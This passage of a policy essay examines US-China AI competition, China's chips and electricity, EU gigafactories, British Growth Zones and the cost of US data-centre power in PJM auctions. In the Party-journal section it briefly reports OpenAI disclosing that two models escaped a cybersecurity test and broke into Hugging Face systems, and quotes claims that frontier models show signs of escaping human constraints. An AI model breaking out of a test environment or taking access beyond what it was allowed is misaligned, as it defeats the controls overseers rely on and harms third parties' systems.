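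Chinese-made AI chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's, but they accounted for more than 41 per cent of shipments in the domestic market in 2025, and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, is expanding its advanced production. Abundant electricity helps because a company can tolerate a less efficient chip if power is cheap. If a Chinese chip draws the same power as an American one but does half as much work, its owner needs twice as many chips and twice the power. China can easily supply the power, but making the extra chips is harder because the United States also restricts exports of the machines that make them.

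Better software can reduce the need for both chips and electricity. Yu argues that efficiency is becoming more important because adding computing power improves model performance less and less. Yu also says that the cost of using a mainstream model has fallen by 99 per cent in three years, but points out that lower costs encourage more use. A more efficient model can therefore still increase total demand for chips.

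### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Critics of a slowdown in American AI often argue that America can slow down only if China does, and that China won't (Thompson, 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). The most serious challenge to this race argument is that China may not be pursuing the same goal. People who make the argument to Thompson often begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

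Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made it a national priority. Government money and policy went into helping companies adopt AI, and they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that American companies were racing each other to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". The companies cited China in their arguments about energy and state laws, and when they asked for access to copyrighted data.

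According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh has also argued that people associated with the United States built and promoted the race narrative almost entirely on their own. A review of the academic and policy literature, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, gives his argument some support. It found that securitisation largely drives the narrative, and that critics say the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

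"Almost entirely" is too strong if the story is about AI competition in general. The State Council wrote about international competition in 2017, Yu wrote about catching up and overtaking, and Beijing Review calls China and the United States the "two main participants in the global AI race". The claim is much better supported if the story is about a race to AGI or superintelligence. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress openly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and no comparable Chinese document has come to light. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays are among the best-known statements of the dominance doctrine, wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party joined the race, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote.

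Many American scholars and officials believe that China is secretly racing towards superintelligence, according to News Times. Chinese scholars deny it. The article names none of these Americans and gives no evidence of a secret race, but secrecy would explain the lack of evidence, so the question is hard to settle from public documents.

Electricity data could not show whether China has a secret AI programme. A cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 0.14 GW, too little to show up in China's national statistics. The chips would be harder to hide, because China would have to smuggle them, rent them abroad or take them from Chinese companies that are already short of them. This makes a very large secret programme less likely, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

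Other public signs suggest more ambition than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's plan to put 1 trillion yuan into the AI industry and official warnings to AI leaders about travelling to the United States. Alibaba's chief executive has said AGI is now the company's primary objective. Jacques Thibodeau (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

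Most of this evidence concerns companies. Alibaba's goals are not necessarily the Chinese government's, just as OpenAI's are not necessarily the US government's. But the Chinese government owns the grid and can direct investment, so it could adopt a company's goal quickly.

### How close are Chinese models?

Chinese companies have shown that they can compete at or near the frontier. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Zhou says came fourth among 189 models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 from the American company Anthropic. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zhou chose these individual results to illustrate Chinese progress, and other scholars at the Fudan centre concede that Chinese models still trail the most advanced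 American systems.

On Arena, a user ranking of the kind Abiri cited, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. Abiri's figure for February 2025 was 1.7 per cent, so Chinese companies seem to have kept up over that year without getting closer, although the Fudan centre presents the gap as narrowing. Chinese companies had far less money to work with, since American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's.

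Chinese companies' practice of publishing model weights is evidence against a race for lasting dominance. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the weights of the models Zhou lists, so American rivals can study them. A company or government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have a strong reason to keep its best model private. Publishing makes more sense for a developer that is slightly behind and wants customers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can publish one model and hold back a better one.

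Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They think American attempts to win could persuade Chinese leaders that they have to race as well, which is the security dilemma applied to AI. If they are right, the claim that China is racing could become true because enough American officials acted on it, and a later Chinese race would not show that those officials had been right at the start.

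### Frontier capability and wide use

A common explanation of the difference is that the United States mainly wants the most capable models, while China mainly wants AI in use everywhere. AI Plus fits this description, because China could meet its 90 per cent adoption target without having the world's best model. The Fudan centre argues that Washington's deeper worry is now that China could industrialise AI on a large scale first, even if it doesn't build the most powerful model first.

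Chinese models are also spreading abroad. Four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. The paper attributes their popularity to low cost and to demand for capable open models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so the ranking probably overstates Chinese companies' share of all AI use. But it does suggest that a slightly worse model can still attract customers, which is hard to reconcile with a winner-take-all race.

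The contrast between the two countries is easy to exaggerate. Trump's Action Plan also calls for wider use of AI and exports of American technology, and David Sacks defined winning partly by whose technology the world uses. Chinese companies train models with trillions of parameters, which strongly suggests that they care about frontier AI too.

The rivalry could be dangerous even if the countries have different goals. If Scharre is right that armed forces are in an "adoption competition", a country that uses AI well could gain a military advantage with second-best models. In an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin listed the great power technology contest among six kinds of threat to China, along with foreign-backed subversion, separatism and espionage, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). Chen wrote that the war between the United States,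 Israel and Iran had shown "the tremendous impact of AI on future warfare and human civilization".

A country that wants AI in every factory and hospital needs a large, dependable electricity supply for years of everyday use, rather than the few enormous sites needed to train the single best model. Cheap power also reduces the cost of every answer an AI model produces. China's electricity advantage is therefore probably worth more in the competition to put AI into wide use than in the competition to build the most advanced models, where its shortage of chips hurts it most.

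### The Party journal's warning

Chinese officials have usually worried more about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, describes Beijing's more immediate fear as AI helping people to tear society apart. News Times reports that Chinese researchers and officials tend to emphasise threats to social stability and state security, including misinformation and chatbots that evade censorship.

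Fear of losing control of AI has nevertheless become more prominent in official media. In January, People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, published a dialogue in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi warned against an "arms race" and said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), an article on *Qiushi*'s website (Zhong Yan, 2026), treated the incident as proof that America's market-led approach paid too little attention to safety.

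*Qiushi* itself published a stronger warning on 16 November, in Qing Yuan's (2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("how to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

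Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau adds that some readers may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Both points are fair, but the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the editors are unlikely to have printed such a sentence carelessly.

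The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries, slow international negotiations and American policy. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of stretching the idea of security to cover AI and using it to justify export controls, and calls on countries to oppose this. Western scholars make a similar criticism of securitisation. The criticism is hard to reconcile with China's own use of national security to block the sale of Manus.

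The proposed remedies are also much milder than the danger. Qing Yuan wants AI always kept under human control, with red lines, but suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. There is a practical case for building trust on easy subjects first, but that would do little in the meantime about models that are already escaping constraints.

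*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), published three days later, reports that some influential members of China's AI policy community have privately expressed growing concern about the risks of frontier models. This makes it less likely that the *Qiushi* passage was only a way to criticise the United States. It also complicates the argument that China isn't racing, because an official who believes in an intelligence explosion has new reasons to fear both AI itself and another country reaching that point first.

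A law would be better evidence of what the government intends. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted that the government had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023. In the meantime, it has regulated AI through narrower rules, including a 2023 measure that requires providers of chatbots and other generative AI services to follow "core socialist values". These rules give officials real power over what a public chatbot may say, but they are much less suited to a model that a company is still training or using only inside its own laboratories, where a loss of control might begin.

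## Britain and the European Union: avoiding dependence on foreign AI

European governments, like China's, worry about relying on foreign suppliers for AI. American companies design the leading chips, run the largest cloud services and train most of the frontier models that Europeans use. Europeans fear that one of these companies, or the US government, could restrict their access during a dispute.

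President Biden's chip export rule of January 2025 gave European officials a reason to fear dependence on foreign AI. It let ten EU countries buy advanced AI chips with few limits but capped sales to the other 17, including Poland, a NATO ally. The Trump administration later dropped the rule, but the officials had seen that an American president could limit their access to computing power.

The EU calls its goal technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to run key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. British ministers say the UK should make AI rather than only use what others develop.

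### Britain's data centres as critical infrastructure

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure. Cook's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK* defines this as infrastructure whose loss could do major harm to essential public services, national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Data centres were the first sector the government had added since space and defence in 2015.

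The UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* justified designating data centres as critical national infrastructure by pointing to the patients' health records, financial data and personal photos they hold. It listed cyberattacks, IT failures and bad weather as threats, and did not mention AI. A team of senior officials would watch for threats, operators would get priority access to the security agencies, and the government would coordinate the emergency services during an incident. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, claimed no exceptional powers, so this is securitisation only in the looser sense. He also hoped the new status would attract investors, and on the same day welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire.

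Kyle's main example was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which disrupted software at 60 per cent of family doctors' practices. The cause was a faulty update from an American security company, not an attack. The designation also covers cloud services run by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so some of the critical national infrastructure that Britain now protects is outside its control. This protection should make a flood or a cyberattack less damaging, but it would not help much if a supplier withdrew.

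### Growth Zones and their power

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers get planning permission and electricity. It looked for sites that could reach at least 500 megawatts by 2030. The first zone was at Culham in Oxfordshire, the home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and others followed in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. In July 2025 the government estimated that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, equivalent to twelve 500-megawatt sites.

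The government planned to give the zones priority as grid capacity became available, and to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations. It also promised electricity discounts from April 2027 of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so the full Scottish discount would save it about £21 million a year.

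The discount is largest in Scotland because Scottish wind farms often produce more power than the lines to England can carry, and the grid operator then pays some farms to switch off. A nearby data centre can use that power. Chinese planners follow the same logic when they send computing to the west of the country.

Biden had required operators on federal land to help test AI models. Britain's Growth Zones have no similar requirement, although the country's renamed AI Security Institute could do the testing.

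### What the defence strategies ask of AI

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 relies heavily on AI. One of its main projects is a "digital targeting web" to link the armed forces' sensors and weapons, which the Ministry of Defence wants by 2027 at a cost of more than £1 billion. A satellite or ship might spot a target for a drone or aircraft to strike, with AI sorting the data and speeding up the decision. A force that fights this way needs its software to keep working throughout a war.

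The National Security Strategy, published the same month, has three pillars, one of which is to increase Britain's "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities". It treats AI as one important technology among several.

These documents give good reasons for secure military computing but weaker ones for 6 GW of data centres, since a targeting system probably needs only a small fraction of that capacity. They also do not specify how much foreign technology a sovereign system can use. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, an American company, to develop AI for military planning and targeting. Ministers can call the result sovereign if Britain controls the data and can keep the system running, but that is a more modest aim than doing without foreign suppliers.

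### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which helps explain why the European Commission prefers to talk about sovereignty and competitiveness. Its main project is the AI gigafactory, a data centre with about 100,000 advanced chips where European companies and researchers could train very large models.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, at the Paris summit where Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the original promise at €20 billion, part of a €200 billion investment programme called InvestAI. By November 2026 the Commission was planning seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise about €30 billion, according to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

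Seven gigafactories would hold about 700,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would draw 0.98 GW, about a fifth of the power of a single 5 GW site of the kind Biden's officials expected American developers to want by 2028.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares American and European investment and capacity in AI computing. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, about 20 times the gigafactory budget. In 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and the EU less than 5 per cent.

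The programme is also late. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, and OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips. By December the Texas site was running an estimated 100,000 chips, as many as a planned gigafactory, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that nobody had started building a gigafactory. According to Stanciuc, the plan has since become part of a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

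A finished gigafactory would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American chip designers. No American cloud company could switch it off, and European developers could train their own models there. But it would almost certainly run on American-designed chips, and its owners would need more of them every few years.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

The EU's 27 leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. A note prepared for them said that providers from outside Europe supply key parts of AI, including computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). American companies are the main suppliers of most of these items, and the note did not single out a hostile state. It also said that Europe needs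 affordable clean energy.

Von der Leyen said afterwards that Europe needed at least €500 billion. Reports differ on what the money is for. Xinhua describes it as general investment in technological sovereignty, while trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) ("EU needs 500 billion euros for AI competition") says it is for AI, including computing power and Europe's own top models. The sum is smaller than what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year.

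trend.at adds that the money should come from private investors and the next EU budget, the same budget that is holding up the gigafactories. The leaders' account of the meeting did not say how governments and investors would share the cost. Von der Leyen promised a financing proposal for their next meeting.

The leaders also heard from two guests. Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of AI models. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has warned for years that AI could escape human control. The discussion covered cybersecurity, jobs, democracy, children's rights and wider safety questions. António Costa, who chaired the meeting, said that "without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed". He plans to return to the subject in February 2027.

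The EU already has binding rules on catastrophic risk. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. The rules apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

Dependence could make these rules harder to enforce. A company that dislikes them can threaten to withhold its best model from Europe, and the threat is more serious if European hospitals and banks already rely on its products. This is one of the better safety arguments for European AI, though a European developer rushing to catch up might resist the rules just as hard.

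### What the words in official texts can show

The leaders in Dublin talked a lot about dependence, but EU law treats AI mainly as a product. In a January 2026 study, Guo and Zhang scored how closely official texts tie other words to "safety" and mapped the links among the texts' main terms. The texts include the AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

The researchers turned each government's texts into a network of words, generally using the same closeness score to decide which words to link. They used two other scores to find the most important words. Degree centrality counts the other words a word is linked to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words, so it picks out the core of a tightly linked group.

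| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.37) | "risk" (0.39) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.29) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.46) | "education" (0.44) | "generated content" (0.48) |

A high-risk AI system must pass a check called a conformity assessment before a company can sell it in the EU. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system whose risks each sector manages, and China as a service whose output must not disturb social order. Officials from all three could therefore sign a statement on "AI safety" while regulating different things.

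That conclusion is plausible, but some of the numbers behind it are weak evidence. In the American texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "robustness". When a 15-word window moves through a text one word at a time, each use of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety", so the American documents seem to have used it only once, right next to "safety". The EU result is much stronger because "health" appears in 975 windows, or about 65 uses, but many of these probably come from the AI Act's stock phrase about health, safety and fundamental rights.

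Word patterns also can't show motives. The EU has strong legal powers over what companies sell in its single market, so its lawyers write about products regardless of what its leaders fear. Chinese officials who write "stability" may be worried about unrest, or they may be using the expected phrase. The documents also differ in type, and a detailed law and a diplomatic initiative would use different words even if the same government wrote both. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts describe how governance is meant to work, which may not be how officials carry it out.

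They also argue that if governments are regulating different things, they can't be competing over a single asset. This doesn't follow, because governments and companies want the same Nvidia chips however each country's laws define AI.

### Slow grids and expensive electricity

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Their main result is that speed matters more to the data centre's owner than the price of electricity. A one-year delay would cost an American data centre about $543 million, or more than 5 per cent of its lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million.

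The reason is that chips earn far more than they cost to power. The model uses an assumed American electricity price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so powering a data centre at 100 megawatts all year would cost about $66 million. The same data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month, enough to cover its annual electricity bill in about ten days.

European projects are slow by this measure. The first column below gives the model's estimates of the time from project approval to first operation, and the second gives reported waits for a grid connection, mostly from the International Energy Agency.

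| | Approval to first operation | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | not given |
| United States | 24 months | 1 to 3 years (up to 7 in northern Virginia) |
| Britain | 34 months | 5 to 7 years |
| Germany | 42 months | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | not in the model | up to 10 years |

The estimates in the first column are shorter because they average the time for a data centre that waits for the grid with the time for one that starts with its own gas turbines. Many American developers now start with turbines, but this is less attractive in Europe, which imports most of its gas. The United States supplies more than half of the EU's liquefied natural gas, so a European data centre built to avoid dependence on American computing could depend on American fuel if it ran on gas.

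Europe's electricity prices may also matter more than the model's main result suggests. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and in 2023 British industry paid about four times as much. In the model, the loss rises linearly with the price. A price three times the American level would cost about $880 million, roughly as much as an 18-month delay, and one four times as high about $1.3 billion.

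These are averages for all industrial customers, and a large data centre may pay less. The ranking took each country's costs into account and still closely followed construction times, with Germany, the slowest, in last place. But shortening Britain's grid queue without addressing prices would probably achieve less than ministers hope, which is an argument for the Growth Zone discounts.

Conditions vary a lot within Europe. France exported a net 89 TWh of electricity in 2024, enough to power two 5 GW data centres, and has prepared sites for developers. Finland has cheap power and a cool climate, and would rank above the United States if American projects took a year longer.

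The model's results depend most on demand for AI. A 5 per cent rise in revenue would add about 8.5 per cent to the data centre's value, more than a year's delay would subtract. The model assumes that customers rent each chip for $10 an hour and that the chips are in use 70 per cent of the time. If AI services became much cheaper, speed and location would look less valuable. The authors call their conclusions tentative, partly because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

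### Carnegie's coalition and the risks of building abroad

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use these results to argue for a coalition of democracies. They think no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but democracies together have enough land, power, capital and manufacturing to stay ahead of China. Members would speed up approval of each other's investments, jointly develop supplies of critical minerals, share research on safety and security, and agree on common rules for reporting incidents. They also argue that catastrophic accidents would be more likely if dictatorships led the AI race, because dictatorships are more likely to hide failures.

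The paper argues that European countries would benefit from hosting data centres because they could tax, inspect and regulate them. In a crisis, their armies and intelligence services would also have computers on home soil. The paper acknowledges that a host country does not automatically control the models a foreign company runs there, and that a local copy of a model falls behind without updates from its developer. A Microsoft data centre in Britain would therefore reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI without ending it.

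The financial model supports the advice on speeding up construction, but it can't show that hosting lets a democracy shape AI's values, because it only measures what a company would earn. The most attractive location in the model is the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. The paper's stated aim is also to change who is ahead without speeding up the AI build-out as a whole. That would be difficult if every member approved projects faster, especially if China responded by doing the same.

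Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines the same issue from the American side. It starts with the Iranian drone attack that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. It also warns that spies could steal a model's weights, foreign courts or governments could force a company to hand over data, and host countries could gain leverage over the United States. On spying, Lawfare notes that American regulators have fewer tools to protect data centres abroad.

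The disagreement is sharpest over leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a group of host countries to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and suggest that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give them influence if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. They present this as a benefit for America's allies, while Brookings considers the same power in a host country's hands a danger to the United States. A coalition would have to persuade American officials to accept some dependence on Europe in return for Europe's dependence on the United States.

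The Brookings paper does not reject foreign hosting. It suggests treating training differently from answering users' questions, because training involves more sensitive assets and does not need to happen near users. The paper is the first in a planned series, so it lists risks without estimating how likely they are. Google's charitable arm funded it, and Google has a large stake in where governments allow data centres.

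One way to apply this would be to train frontier models in the United States and run them in Europe. Europeans would get fast services and some tax revenue, but the most capable models would remain American. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly advised the US government to help other countries get useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute".

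## The 2026 dispute over data centres and who pays for their power

Plans to build data centres faster depend on the places that would host them, and many of those places in the United States turned against data centres in 2026. In April, President Trump found that a stronger grid was essential to national defence. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state environmental permits for large new data centres for up to a year. No state had done this before, although New York has few large data centres, as Izaguirre (2026) reported in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*.

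### New York's pause

Hochul's order covers data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, enough to run and cool about 36,000 AI chips. According to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*, the state's environmental department must put on hold any application it had not already judged complete, while another department studies how data centres affect energy supply, water, air and noise. Local governments can still issue their own permits. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

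The state legislature's tougher bill set the threshold at 20 megawatts, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. The law firm Cuddy & Feder calls the order a significantly scaled-back version of that bill, which Hochul no longer needed to sign.

Hochul gave several reasons, including water supplies and the state's clean energy targets, but none concerned catastrophic risk from AI. Her financial reason bears most on the defence argument. Utilities may build lines and substations for data centres that never open, leaving other customers to pay for them. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to New York's grid, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025.

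The order probably has very little direct effect on the national build-out. It matters more as a precedent, since about a dozen other states are considering similar measures.

### Which powers are federal

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales, in which power plants sell to utilities, and the regional markets where those sales happen. States largely control what utilities charge homes and businesses, and how utilities divide the cost of local wires among those customers. States and local governments also issue many of the permits developers need.

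Trump's April findings don't change this division. They let the Energy Department help pay for a transformer factory or a transmission line, but not issue a New York permit or set a household's rate. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, argues that no institution has authority over both how the wholesale market treats uncertain demand and which retail customers pay for it. Sofi concedes that some of the resulting friction is federalism working as Congress intended.

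A state can sometimes get its way even when it loses in court. In 2021 Pennsylvania's utility commission refused a transmission project because it saw too little benefit for the state's own customers, although repeated studies had found that the line's overall benefits far exceeded its cost. Federal courts overturned the refusal in 2023, but CSIS's *Strategic Thinking on Electric Transmission in the Age of AI* concludes that the project will in all likelihood never go ahead. Federal officials also got their way despite losing in court over the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which kept running.

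### What the Ratepayer Protection Pledge can do

Trump's main answer on cost is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven large technology companies accepted on 4 March 2026. In the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, Trump (2026) wrote that data centres support "our economic and national security" and that AI companies must not pass their energy costs on to the American people.

The companies made five commitments, which appear in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026):

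- They will build, bring or buy new power supply to meet their new demand.
- They will pay for the grid upgrades that their data centres require.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power brought online for them whether they use it or not.
- They will hire and train local workers.
- They will help grid operators in emergencies, where possible by making their backup generators available.

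The third commitment addresses Hochul's worry. If a company reserves power for a site and then abandons the site, the company pays instead of its neighbours. State regulators can hold companies to the Pledge in negotiations. Republican governors in Montana, Wyoming and Missouri joined it in July.

The Pledge is nonbinding, as the law firm McDermott's *White House's "BYOG" policy creates opportunities* notes, and Trump's proclamation sets no penalty for breaking it. The companies agreed only to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates, and developers that did not sign have made no commitment. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) report in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* that energy market experts doubted from the first day that it would protect households. Trump later asked Congress to put protection for ratepayers into law, E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting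 pressure on data centers back home* reports.

Even if the companies kept every promise, the way the largest American electricity market sets its prices would cause another problem.

### How a forecast becomes a bill

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. New York is not among them, but the cost of expected data centres is easiest to measure in PJM.

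PJM holds auctions for capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available in a future year. It forecasts the highest demand in that year, adds a reserve, and accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until they cover the total. Every plant it accepts receives the same price for capacity, on top of what the plant earns from selling electricity.

Suppose a region needs 100 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, so its customers pay $10,000 a day. A data centre then asks for another 5 MW, and the extra supply is available only at $150. Every plant now receives $150 per megawatt, so the total rises to $15,750. The data centre pays $750 of this and the other customers pay $15,000, which is 50% more than before, even though the data centre pays in full for what it uses.

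The auction for June 2027 to May 2028 took place in December 2025. PJM bought 134,479 MW at $333.44 per megawatt-day:

- Per day: 134,479 MW × $333.44 = about $44.8 million.
- Over 365 days: $44.8 million × 365 = about $16.4 billion.

The price for 2024/2025 had been only $28.92, according to a State of New Jersey report (2026). Data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase of about 5,250 MW in PJM's peak demand forecast from one auction to the next, the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported.

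Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated that data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion total, or 39.6 per cent. It reached this figure by recalculating the auction result without them. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, roughly 95 per cent, came from forecast demand from data centres that did not yet exist but might by 2027.

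The $6.5 billion reflects a shortage of new power plants as well as growth in demand, because Monitoring Analytics largely held the supply of plants fixed. A price cap in PJM's auction held the actual price down; without it, the total would have been about $26.3 billion. The auction's price floor, $179.55, limited how far the price could fall in the scenario without data centres, which made their effect look smaller. Some utilities own power plants or have long contracts, so they don't pay the auction price on everything they use. Rather than a bill that data centres ran up, the $6.5 billion seems best read as Sofi treats it, as a measure of how much money is at stake when planners act on data centres that nobody has built.

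Data centres have already raised current prices through earlier capacity auctions. From January to July 2026, they added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale power price through the capacity market, or 9 per cent of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more a month if its supplier passed on the whole amount. This excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission charges.

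PJM published its next auction results on the day Hochul signed her order. The price hit the cap again, at $325, and supply was 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target. PJM (2026) said the shortfall meant thinner reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) put the data centres' share at $6.3 billion for this auction and $29.4 billion over four auctions.

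High prices are meant to encourage companies to build power plants, but the New Jersey report found that investors were holding back, partly because they could not tell how many data centres would be built and partly because PJM kept considering new rules. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, won the price cap through a complaint to FERC, and his administration credits its interventions with saving consumers about $45 billion. But a cap also reduces what a new plant can earn, and PJM has warned that the region needs to preserve the incentive to build.

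### Requests that never become data centres

Developers often ask several utilities about the same project before choosing a site. If each utility counts the request, one data centre can appear in the forecasts two or three times. FERC has warned about this double counting, and PJM now checks whether large requests are duplicates and how likely they are to go ahead.

Requests for power from the utility AEP Ohio fell sharply once developers had to commit money to them. Developers had asked for more than 30,000 MW. When the utility made them pay for formal studies, about 13,000 MW remained. After it asked for collateral and binding agreements, they signed contracts for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original total. Some of the developers who withdrew requests may have had real projects and taken them elsewhere. Another 12,219 MW was already under contract before the new terms began, so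 the real demand in Ohio is still very large.

Ohio's rules did not automatically change PJM's forecast. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that AEP Ohio kept sending PJM high demand forecasts after its customers' commitments had shrunk. The utility replies that it is updating its forecasts to count only demand with signed contracts.

Two proposals would address the problem within the auction. Monitoring Analytics (2026) proposes taking new data centres out of the main auction and matching them with new power plants under 15-year contracts. PJM moved partly in this direction on 13 August 2026, when it asked FERC to let it exclude new large users without new supply to serve them, starting with the auction for 2029/2030. Those users would get an interim service instead. Either change would probably protect households better than the Pledge, because it would stop unbuilt data centres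 from raising the price everyone pays.

States have acted in the meantime. On 18 August Shapiro removed data centres from Pennsylvania's fast-track permitting programme and required developers to make binding commitments to pay for the infrastructure they need. The state, which had earlier gone to federal regulators over prices, made these changes while the federal government was asking for faster permits.

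### Data centres and arms factories on the same grid

Sofi finds the clearest defence interest in PJM's region, because much of the heavy industry that supplies arms makers is there. The region has 55 per cent of American capacity for making titanium, 50 per cent for aluminium, 31 per cent for steel and 12 per cent for semiconductors, according to *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, a March 2026 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

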